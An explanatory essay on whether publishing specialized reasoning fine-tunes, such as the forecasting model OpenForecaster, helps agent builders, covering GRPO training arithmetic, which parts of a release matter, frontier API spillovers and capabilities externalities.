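# Does publishing specialized reasoning fine-tunes speed up AI agents?

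## Fine-tuned reasoning models, agents and what a release contains

A specialized reasoning fine-tune is an existing language model trained further to reason better at one kind of task, such as forecasting, research or advice. Starting from a finished model costs far less than building one, so university groups and small companies can make fine-tunes, not just large laboratories. Some do so partly to avoid paying the leading AI companies, whose income also supports the development of autonomous agents. If they then publish their model, anyone can download it, including people who build agents, so a project intended partly to avoid helping agent development may end up helping it. Whether it does, and how much, depends on what a fine-tune consists of and which parts are released.

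### Models, weights and access

A language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one, usually a likely one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly the model's internal units act on one another. In pre-training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

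A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Writing these steps takes more computation per question and helps most with problems that break down into smaller ones, as in mathematics and programming.

A company can sell access to a model without releasing its weights. The customer's software sends text to an application programming interface (API), and the company runs the model on its own machines and sends text back. A frontier API is paid online access of this kind to a leading company's model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but they still don't give customers a copy of the weights.

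With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and train it further. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a slightly stricter standard, which also calls for the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), an account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it. "Open source", a common label for such models, is usually too generous. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that most of these releases leave out the training pipeline and the datasets, without which nobody can repeat the training from start to finish. They also stress that a developer cannot undo an open release, whereas a closed model can still be opened at any later date.

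### Two ways of training a model further

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. A person or a stronger model has to supply the answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, describes a set of 776,000 problems with worked solutions for this stage.

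Reinforcement learning from outcomes doesn't require worked solutions. The model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward setup is the scoring rule together with any grading model used to produce the scores. The developer needs only to recognize a good result, not to know the reasoning that leads to it. The method therefore suits mathematics, where a program can compare final answers, and code, where it can run tests. It also suits forecasting, because predictions can be scored once the outcome is known.

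Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, were told that supervised fine-tuning is the practical choice when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. Supervised fine-tuning can use a single good example, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task that differ in quality.

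### GRPO with four answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it as a less compute-intensive substitute for an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization. The older method trains a second model, typically about as large as the main one, to estimate how much reward to expect, then compares each answer's reward with that estimate. GRPO drops the second model and uses the group's average reward instead.

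Suppose the question is a mathematics problem, and the reward is 1 for the correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The model answers four times, and the answers differ because it draws its tokens partly at random. Only answer B is right, so the group's mean reward is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this mean, which is positive for an answer better than the group's average and negative for a worse one.

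The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. The squares of the four differences from the mean average 0.1875, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| B | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
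| C | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The algorithm then changes the weights slightly, making the tokens of answer B more probable in reply to this question and those of the other three less probable, in proportion to their advantages. *DeepSeekMath* also uses a clipping rule that discourages large changes in a single update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with the next batch of questions. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces a muddled step in answer B along with the good ones. The method relies on these errors averaging out over many thousands of answers. In the paper's own run, with 64 answers to each question, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

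The division looks like a technicality, but it changes which questions count. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that it gives too much weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong for the model, and they remove it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the effect for right-or-wrong rewards. If k answers out of G are right, the standard deviation is

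σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The strength of the update is proportional to σ with division and to σ² without it. With division, a group of 64 answers with only one right changes the weights about a quarter as strongly as an evenly split group. Without division, it changes them only about 6% as strongly. The extra influence that division gives lopsided groups may not be a defect, though it is called a "bias". In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, the version with division improved on the hardest questions, while the version without it stalled on them.

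Either way, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward, because every advantage is zero. If the model answers correctly with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same reward with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For four answers and p = 0.25, that is about 32% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculated a rate of 44% for groups of eight on a large collection of mathematics problems. The questions therefore have to be the right difficulty for the model. A set that worked well for one model may be too easy for a stronger one, which limits how much other people gain from downloading it.

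### Advisers and agents

When a model serves as an adviser, it answers a question and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. Since a language model only produces text, the software around it, called the scaffolding, carries out the actions. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools. If the model writes a command to open a file, for example, the scaffolding runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the budget runs out.

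This loop doesn't require a different kind of weights. Suppose a forecasting model puts the chance of an interest-rate cut at 70%. An analyst can think that forecast over, or a program can use the same forecast to buy bonds.

One set of weights can fill both roles, but not necessarily equally well. An agent has to write tool commands in the right format, recover when one of them fails and keep track of a long job. Fine-tuning on single questions doesn't train any of these skills directly. The scaffolding also matters a good deal. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares seven scaffoldings on one software task. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters completed the task under all of them, but it used about 17,000 tokens with the most economical scaffolding and 2.4 million with another. One model on one task is thin evidence for a general rule, but the result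 suggests that an agent builder (a company, laboratory or individual that trains or assembles agents) can gain or lose a great deal without changing the weights.

Advisers and agents differ less in how they are trained than in how they are used. *CWM* (2025), a paper about an open-weight model for research on code generation, describes a language model "employed as an agent" that chooses each action based on the instructions, its earlier actions and their results. Software checks the outcome and gives a single reward at the end. The arithmetic in the table above would be the same if the four answers were four attempts at repairing a program.

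An agent builder also needs an environment, which is a set of tasks with tools and automatic scoring for training or testing a model. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as building a table of revenue by region and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a single task between $200 and $2,000. Many mathematics problems need no environment because the model uses no tools. A fine-tune that only reads a prompt and writes an answer does not need one either, so its maker has less to publish that is specific to agents.

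### The parts of a release

A developer who publishes a fine-tune chooses among several separate things, and they are useful to different people.

| Part | What it lets a stranger do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the finished model, train it further, or use its answers as training examples for another model |
| Training data | Train a different model on the same material, or check what went into this one |
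| Data-generation pipeline | Make fresh training data, for later events or another subject |
| Reward setup | Score the answers of other models in the same way |
| Training code | Repeat the run, or adapt it to another model or task |
| Environment | Let a model practice a task with tools, or test it there |
| Written paper | Learn which choices worked, and rebuild missing parts by hand |

The recipe is everything an outsider needs to repeat the training run, apart from the finished weights: the data pipeline, reward, algorithm, settings and code. A release can include the weights, the recipe or both. Someone with only the weights has a working model but can't make the next one the same way. That takes the recipe, which anyone who pays for a training run can also apply to a newer and better model.

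*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, makes a similar distinction. Its lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights and some documentation, which is enough for others to study, modify and build on the model. The middle class adds the training and testing code. Only the top class requires the datasets and the code that prepared them, and the framework describes data as the part that developers most often withhold. The scheme fits reasoning fine-tunes imperfectly because it has no separate entry for a reward setup and lists simulation environments as supporting tools, although these may be the parts that took the most work for a model that learns from rewards.

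A partial release can leave outside teams with a lot still to build. The package that accompanies *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contains the training prompts and a set of reward specifications, but not the complete training code. According to the paper, reproducing the run also requires the software that generates answers and computes rewards at scale, the optimization scripts, the configuration files and the routines for handling checkers that fail. A competent team could write all of this, but it would take time.

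*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), for example, fully releases the forecasting model OpenForecaster, with its weights, data and code. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) releases its forecasting model only partially. It links to the weights and training data and gives the reward formula and several training settings, but it lists no training code and refers readers to the company's website for data generation.

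## The argument that publishing a fine-tune cancels the benefit of avoiding frontier APIs

Buying access to a frontier API helps the company that sells it, through revenue, usage data or demand. A toolmaker can avoid giving that help by fine-tuning an open-weight model instead. But publishing the fine-tune's weights or recipe helps people who build agents. The argument against publishing is that a toolmaker who does this may help agent development more than an ordinary paying API customer does.

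### What an API purchase contributes

Customers of frontier APIs contribute to agent development most plainly through revenue. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar, describes a cycle in which revenue pays for computing power, which makes better models possible, and those models bring in more revenue. She names agents that run continuously and act across tools as the next phase. Inside the company, agentic work already accounts for 99.8% of the tokens that models produce each week, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). A customer who buys only forecasts still pays into the budget that funds agents.

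Purchases are also evidence of demand. Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears, and OpenAI lists API consumption among the factors it considers before investing. A customer's usage may therefore support OpenAI's expansion slightly more than the fee alone would, because it also helps justify the next data center.

A company that can raise billions by selling shares doesn't depend on any one customer's fees. If it lost them, it could sell slightly more shares, and the loss would fall on its existing shareholders rather than on its research. In *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, Watts wished for a safety organization that would host an open model, so that his subscription money could go there instead of to an AI company. One commenter replied that $20 a month is nothing to worry about and that donating $10 a year would more than offset it, but admitted to not having thought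 much about that ratio. A toolmaker with thousands of users would also spend far more than $20 a month.

Usage data is the weakest part of the case, because the default terms keep API traffic out of training. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent to its API unless the customer opts in. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid the company to train on what customers submit or receive. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* had a similar rule for paid use in April 2025.

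Customers can choose to let the companies train on their data, and some are rewarded for it. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes a program that gives some customers up to a million free tokens a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones in exchange for sharing traffic, which informs later training. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe an opt-in partner program that also permits training. The companies keep some data for other purposes too. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse. Still, a toolmaker who worries only about supplying training data can prevent that in the API's settings, so the remaining arguments for leaving the API concern revenue and demand.

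A toolmaker that fine-tunes its own model is still a frontier lab's customer if it uses a frontier model to write training questions or grade answers. The lab's contract may also forbid this use. Anthropic, for example, bars customers from using its services to train competing models, though it isn't obvious whether a narrow forecasting model competes with a general assistant.

### The argument in five premises

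1. Publication puts reusable parts in agent builders' hands. This is false if no agent builder takes up the release, or if the release leaves out whatever they would want from it. Download counts are poor evidence either way, since they don't show what people do with the files. Agent builders' own papers and model descriptions are better.
2. Those parts improve agents. The direct test is to train the same base model with and without the published part, run both versions in the same scaffolding and compare them on agent tasks. If the scores are equal, or the fine-tuned version does worse, the premise fails for that part.
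3. Agent builders would not soon have had equivalent parts anyway. An earlier release that does the same job would defeat this premise. So would a record of several teams arriving at the same method within weeks of each other.
4. The help to agent builders exceeds the API spillover that the toolmaker avoided. Testing this takes an estimate of both in the same unit. A large avoided API bill together with slight reuse would defeat it.
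5. Closed distribution, which lets people use the model without giving the public its weights, would prevent that help at an acceptable cost. The premise fails if outsiders can rebuild the fine-tune from its answers or from a written paper, because keeping the weights closed then prevents little. It also fails if closure drives away the people the tool is meant for, especially if they go back to a frontier API.

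The first four premises yield the conclusion that publication cancels the benefit of avoiding the API. The fifth turns that conclusion into advice to keep the weights closed. A rough formula shows how the first three combine:

release spillover ≈ number of builders × monthly gain to each × months gained

"Months gained" is the time between the release and the date when builders would have had something as good from elsewhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten agent builders adopt a published reward setup and each gains the equivalent of $2,000 a month. If something as good would otherwise have arrived six months later, the release spillover is 10 × $2,000 × 6 = $120,000. If it would have arrived in two weeks, the spillover is about $10,000. If the API purchases the toolmaker avoided would have been worth $30,000 to agent development, publication more than cancels the benefit of avoiding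 them in the six-month case but not in the two-week case. Showing that a fine-tune improves agents therefore can't settle the matter by itself, because the outcome also depends on how soon builders would have had an equivalent anyway.

Publishing also increases the avoided spillover. If three more toolmakers download the model and give up equally large API purchases, the avoided spillover rises to 4 × $30,000 = $120,000, and the two sides are equal in the six-month case. Counting every agent builder who benefits from the release but only one toolmaker who leaves the API overstates the argument. However, closed distribution could also draw some of these toolmakers away from the API, so only those who need the weights themselves count in favor of publishing.

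### Capabilities externalities

The worry that useful work on one thing speeds up AI in general is older than reasoning fine-tunes. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, discuss it for research meant to reduce existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. When researchers train a model that scores better on some measure of safety, they may have improved only that property, or they may have made the model more capable in general and raised its safety score as a result. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the general gain a capabilities externality. A more capable model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage, so they don't regard the externality as bad in itself. They advise researchers to measure both effects and to prefer work that improves safety relative to general capabilities.

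Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a checklist. In it, they ask whether the work facilitates research on any of many general goals, including prediction, reasoning, planning, researching and sequential decision-making, and whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do the task. They also ask researchers to name a way their own work could hasten general capabilities. A forecasting fine-tune plainly facilitates research on at least one of the listed goals, and a research assistant probably does too. Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single answer is decisive.

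One of their worked examples, a set of text games for testing whether agents behave morally, depends on what would have happened anyway. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the researchers changed a widely used software library so that it generated text faster. They disclosed this as a contribution to general capabilities, but left the box for general goals unticked because other tools already offered similar speedups. Premise 3 applies here because the change was useful to others but they hardly needed it.

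Tools for judgement are a borderline case under the checklist. Hendrycks and Mazeika include machine learning for better decisions by political leaders among their safety research areas, and they imagine systems that forecast geopolitical events better than any person. But they call the area "tentative" because it would be less fruitful if capabilities externalities proved hard to avoid. Their remarks on truthfulness suggest one way to limit these externalities. They argue that greater accuracy is a general capability, so safety researchers should concentrate on honesty and calibration. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. By that standard, a fine-tune that makes a model's stated probabilities more trustworthy is safer to publish than one that teaches it to work out more about the world, though forecasting scores usually reward both improvements.

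We can't tell how large the externality is from a list of words, since almost any useful adviser involves reasoning. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) instead combined chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capabilities score, then checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety benchmarks followed it. For one test of how well models satisfy human preferences, the correlation was 79%. They also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be separate from general capabilities, which is a good reason to distrust confident verbal arguments on either side of this question.

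Their method doesn't test premise 2, though. Forecasting and general ability could be highly correlated across many models only because generally better models forecast better. The argument against publishing depends on whether training a model on forecasts makes it better at other things, which only a training experiment can show.

### Understanding and building

One possible reason to expect little help for agents is that predicting events and building new things require different methods. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes AI that helps people understand and predict the world from AI that helps them build technology. Epistemics here means the ways people form beliefs. The first category includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy,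 while the second includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. The hope is to advance understanding faster than building, so that people see the dangers of new technologies before they have to face them.

Forethought gives four reasons to think this is possible. Builders usually get better feedback because, for example, a program either runs or crashes. They can more often rely on precise mathematical models. Their problems divide more easily into specialized pieces, while understanding draws on a lot of messy information from many fields. Questions about the world are also more often political, so correcting for bias matters more. Forethought acknowledges exceptions to all four reasons and concludes only that the best methods probably differ enough to leave some room for advancing one side separately.

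The first reason is weakest for this kind of fine-tune, because short-range forecasts get good feedback. A developer who assembles thousands of questions with known outcomes makes forecasting more like coding, at least for training. Part of the essay's case for AI-generated forecasting questions is that they turn computing power into better forecasts. Agent builders want to do the same for their own tasks.

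The other three reasons are stronger. Weighing a dozen conflicting news reports about a coalition government probably gives a model little practice at repairing software. So the distinction supports publishing finished forecasting weights, and the questions used to train them, more than publishing a new method for generating and scoring tasks. Forethought makes a similar distinction within its own field, encouraging work on forecasting questions and on dating old documents but declining to recommend work on pre-training with machine-written data. It expects that work to be very useful for AI capabilities and thinks other researchers will do it anyway.

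### Replies that accept some acceleration

Someone can accept that a tool will speed up AI a little and still want to build it. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that even a small head start could matter when AI is changing quickly. If good forecasting or better coordination tools arrive a few months before a dangerous capability instead of after, people can use them to prepare.

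Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sets out the relevant comparison, between the expected benefit of having the application earlier and how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued it and advanced AI therefore arrived somewhat later. It suggests that however bad someone thinks faster AI progress is, the application will probably be worth it in some cases. It adds that going without such applications will do more harm as AI takes over more of the world's important work.

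That comparison is about whether to build a tool, and its answer may not apply to publishing one. If a ministry can already use a forecasting model through its maker's website, the ministry's better decisions come from building the model, and publishing it adds nothing to them. The benefit of publishing comes only from people whom closed distribution can't serve, such as users with secret data, outside auditors and other toolmakers. That benefit, rather than the whole value of better forecasting, has to outweigh whatever extra acceleration publication causes.

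Hendrycks and Mazeika are less willing to accept the trade. They note that plenty of people already work on general capabilities, so safety researchers can let others advance reasoning and then use the results. For a toolmaker, this would mean waiting for better open-weight models. But when many others are advancing the same abilities, one more release speeds up progress less, which weakens the case against publishing.

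Some proponents of AI tools for judgement go further and say that the harm from such tools is self-limiting. They argue that developers can use the tools to forecast whether further improvements would do more harm than good, and stop if so. Better forecasts should also make AI companies wiser about safety as well as faster at research, and should make the governments and rivals that could restrain them wiser too.

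The reply works best for a developer who can still stop. Nobody can recall published weights, so the forecast has to be right before the release. Such forecasts are among the hardest to make, because the effects are years away and depend on what other people would otherwise have done. Forethought points out that for forecasts more than a year ahead there are no known outcomes to train on. A model that predicts next month's elections well may not predict the effects of its own publication well. A company could also use better predictions to choose its experiments while ignoring what the same tools imply about safety. The proponents acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely.

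### A negotiation aid and a model that ranks experiments

Two hypothetical tools show how much the effect of publishing a fine-tune depends on its subject. The first reads what each party to a negotiation wants and proposes agreements they might all accept. The second ranks a researcher's list of ten possible machine-learning training runs by how much each is likely to improve results. Both tools only give advice, and both involve the kind of reasoning on Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist.

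The negotiation aid would help agent development in general only if its skill carried over to other work, such as programming. Agent builders might want it for agents that haggle over prices, but it would improve only that kind of agent at that one job. Forethought considers negotiation tools peripheral to core AI progress. They could speed up AI by attracting investment or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and according to the appendices, the net effect would probably be very small.

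The experiment-ranking model could help AI agents even if its skill doesn't carry over to other tasks. An agent that does AI research has to decide which experiments to run on a limited computing budget, and it could consult the model when making that choice. If the predictions are good enough to help a person choose, they are probably good enough to help the agent. The model counts as building rather than understanding, even though it produces forecasts, because its subject is AI research, which Forethought names as a central example of building. Premise 3 is less certain. The largest companies have records of their own experiments, presumably far more than an outsider could collect, so publication would mainly help smaller agent builders.

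Closed distribution also suits the experiment-ranking model better. Safety researchers could use it to choose their own experiments, and Forethought puts automated safety research among the applications most worth accelerating. There are few enough of these researchers for the toolmaker to serve them on request. Parties to a tense negotiation, however, may refuse to send their confidential positions to someone else's server, and each side may want to check the model for bias before relying on it. The toolmaker could give them private copies, but each copy would add to the risk of a leak. Forethought also warns of a risk unrelated to agents, that some coordination tools could help small groups take and keep power.

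These differences apply to the weights and the training data. The training code could be nearly the same for both tools, because GRPO compares scores regardless of the questions' subject. If the maker of the negotiation aid had to invent a way to score long conversations with several parties, that scoring method might be more useful to agent builders than the finished model.

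## How a forecasting fine-tune is made: questions, reward and results

OpenForecaster is a good fine-tune to examine because Chandak and colleagues published nearly all of it. They made it by training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model with eight billion parameters, on questions about the news, such as which country would host a summit or who would win a vote. OpenForecaster gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right.

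### From news articles to questions

Training a forecaster takes thousands of questions with known answers. Waiting for new events to supply them would be slow, so developers use questions about recent events whose outcomes they already know. These events happened after the model's training data ends, so the model has little information about them and can still try to forecast them.

Earlier projects took most of their questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Most of these questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that reasons badly still gets about half of them right, and training reinforces the bad reasoning. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists such easily earned rewards as one of the three main difficulties of training forecasters. Chandak and colleagues wanted questions with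 many possible answers, so they had language models write them from news articles.

The questions came from 248,321 articles from June 2023 to April 2025, mostly from Forbes and the Hindustan Times. One model, DeepSeek-v3, wrote three questions per article, each with background, rules for settling it and an answer from the article. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, then checked and edited the questions.

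| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Drop questions that the article doesn't clearly settle, or that don't ask about the future | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove leaked answers | 150,500 |
| Keep only short answers that aren't numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep only events after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Only 7% of the questions remained after filtering. To check these, Chandak and colleagues gave them to a larger model together with their source articles, and it answered 95% correctly. So most of the answers recorded in the dataset are correct.

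A leaked answer is one that the question's own text reveals. One sample question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. If its background mentioned a vote on Yulia Svyrydenko's nomination, a model could copy her name instead of forecasting. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, although DeepSeek-v3 had instructions to avoid this. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a plain text search caught the rest.

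To test how much the cleaning mattered, Chandak and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings but different questions. The copy trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions forecast worse than it had before training, perhaps because it learned to look for leaked answers. The copy trained on 30,000 questions cleaned of leaks improved. The third copy improved more, with only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter and a third as many training steps. *Curating the Future*, the paper's version for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, includes this finding in its abstract, so readers can learn to filter for leaks without downloading the code.

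Wrong or unknown dates can also let the model see answers. OpenForecaster reads up to five short extracts from news articles before it answers. Search engines are a risky source for these extracts because publishers update old pages, so Chandak and colleagues used a fixed archive and only included articles from at least a month before the recorded date of the outcome. An extract could still contain the result, because newspapers report some events late. The team corrected the dates of the test questions but not those of the training questions, to save money. No one outside Qwen's developer knows exactly when the model's knowledge ends, so some training questions about 2024 may have tested its memory.

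The team spent about $2,200 making the training questions and another $800 making the test questions, for which it used paid models from OpenAI and xAI. The final training run took about 1,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, out of about 20,000 for all the experiments. Someone who copies the recipe can skip most of the other 19,000 hours because the paper reports which choices worked. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that would save up to $47,500, while the final run would cost $2,500.

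### The reward

During training, a small grading model decides whether the forecaster's answer means the same as the recorded one, so that "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Hinton". The score then depends on whether the answer is right and on q, the probability that the forecaster gave it:

S′ = 2q − q² if the answer is right

S′ = −q² if the answer is wrong

Chandak and colleagues call this a Brier score. The usual Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. With S′, higher scores are better, and an answer with q = 0 always gets 0.

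*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same formula to train models on factual questions and mathematics. OpenForecaster's reward adds an accuracy term, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right. Its expected score under S′ is

p(2q − q²) + (1 − p)(−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is never positive and disappears when q = p. The model therefore does best by stating the true chance, and its expected score is then p². The accuracy term adds p to the expected score whatever the model says about its confidence, which gives

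p + p² − (q − p)²

The best report is still q = p, and its expected value is now p + p². Both p² and p + p² rise with p, so a model that can choose between several answers should pick the most likely one.

If the best behavior is the same under both rewards, it may seem pointless to add the accuracy term. The difference is in how much the model gains from trying. Take a hard question on which the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right:

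| | S′ alone | Accuracy + S′ |
|---|---|---|
| Guess with q = 0.1, right | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| Guess with q = 0.1, wrong | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Average for the guess | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| "Unknown" with q = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under S′ alone, an honest guess scores only 0.01 higher on average than "Unknown". Adding the accuracy term raises the margin to 0.11.

Overconfidence makes the difference larger. If the model gives the same guess a probability of 30%, its expected score under S′ falls to 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, so answering "Unknown" would score higher. In general, a guess has a negative expected score under S′ alone whenever the stated probability is more than twice the true one, which can easily happen before the model is well calibrated. With the accuracy term, the 30% guess still earns 0.07, and guessing beats "Unknown" until the stated probability reaches about 43%.

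After training with S′ alone, the forecaster answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, compared with about 4% when the reward also included accuracy. Chandak and colleagues attribute the "Unknown" answers to the small reward for correct low-confidence guesses, which gave the model little reason to explore possible answers. On 207 validation questions from The Guardian, training with the combined reward gave higher accuracy than training with S′ alone, and an equally good S′. Training with accuracy alone pushed S′ below zero, so the model would have scored better on S′ by giving every answer a probability of zero.

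The log score, another common scoring rule, could not replace S′ here. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose a model gets 1 for a right answer, plus the log score of its confidence q. If its answer has an even chance of being right and it honestly reports q = 0.5, it averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward never favors a worse answer in this way, because the Brier penalty, unlike the log penalty, has a limit. The problem arises only when the model chooses its own answer, so the log score is safe for yes-or-no questions about a fixed event.

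### Comparing forecasts without inflating small differences

Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster with GRPO, using eight answers to each question. They left out the division by the standard deviation, partly because an earlier forecasting paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), had reported that the standard method could make a model extremely overconfident, reduce its output to gibberish or make training collapse.

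Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and the model makes two forecasts, 0% and 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the 0% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.04. If it does happen, the 20% forecast is better by 0.36. Over many such events, the 20% forecast is better by an average of 0.2 × 0.36 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.04. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better forecast +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap. The 0% forecast is better four times out of five, so training favors it.

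The same thing could happen to an agent that has to state its chance of success on any task where luck affects the result. A developer who knows about the problem can fix it by deleting one operation from the code.

### How well OpenForecaster forecast

For the main test, Chandak and colleagues generated 1,000 questions about events from May to August 2025, after Qwen3's release. They drew the questions from articles in Al Jazeera, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV, none of which had supplied training questions. The team dropped questions that a model with web search couldn't answer, corrected dates and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 302 questions. They graded the answers with a different model from the one used in training, so OpenForecaster couldn't benefit from having learned the training grader's quirks.

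OpenForecaster had a better S′ than GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 15 times as many parameters. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but slightly less accurate than the other large models in the comparison. It got only 33% of the questions right. With 302 questions, chance could move that figure by about five percentage points either way, so small gaps in accuracy are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

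The team also tested models on 86 questions from FutureX, another group's forecasting benchmark, choosing yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from July and August 2025. On these, OpenForecaster was the most accurate model by a large margin, and its Brier score was close to the best. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, it beat several larger models but did clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

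The gains varied by question type and topic. In a smaller experiment, training Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions raised its S′ on other open-ended questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. The open-ended training did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the final training run. On the validation set, accuracy rose from 22% to 33% for world news but didn't change for sport, though these categories had only 20 and 37 questions.

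The paper also tests whether the model's forecasts were logically consistent, for example whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but the appendix gives 15% and 4%. The appendix also reports that the model became less consistent about opposites.

The training data also improved other models. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model, by 25 percentage points, putting it ahead of the much larger Qwen3-235B. An outsider could therefore get much of the benefit from the data without using OpenForecaster's weights. Chandak and colleagues also found better calibration on some benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

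These comparisons are now out of date. According to the developers' own summary, *OpenForecaster*, they used only models released before April 2025 for FutureX, so that none would have later knowledge. Much stronger models have appeared since, and an agent builder today has little reason to choose an eight-billion-parameter model for its 2025 forecasting scores. The questions are also becoming outdated, because newer models have already learned the answers to many of them. But the pipeline can still produce new questions. For *AlphaBet* (2026), a project on forecasting agents, researchers used it to make another 52,183 questions about events from August 2025 to February 2026.

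### Future-as-Label and the service behind it

*Future-as-Label*, published within weeks of OpenForecaster, describes a similar method. Turtel and colleagues at Lightning Rod Labs trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about the news, a tenth as many as OpenForecaster used. The model read only articles from before a cutoff date. A separate model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, determined the outcomes from later articles without seeing the forecasts. The reward was the log score, and the training algorithm compared four forecasts per question, again without dividing by the standard deviation.

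On 293 Metaculus questions, training lowered the model's standard Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179, an improvement of 27%. Qwen3-235B scored 0.211 on the same questions. Training also lowered calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. This measure groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often the events happened. On 500 questions that Turtel and colleagues generated, the Brier score improved by 19%.

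The 27% improvement looks less impressive because the original model was hardly better than someone answering 50% to every question, who would have scored 0.25. The test questions also begin in February 2025, two months before Qwen3's release, so its training data is more likely to include some of their outcomes than those of OpenForecaster's test questions. But the original model would have had the same advantage, so this probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

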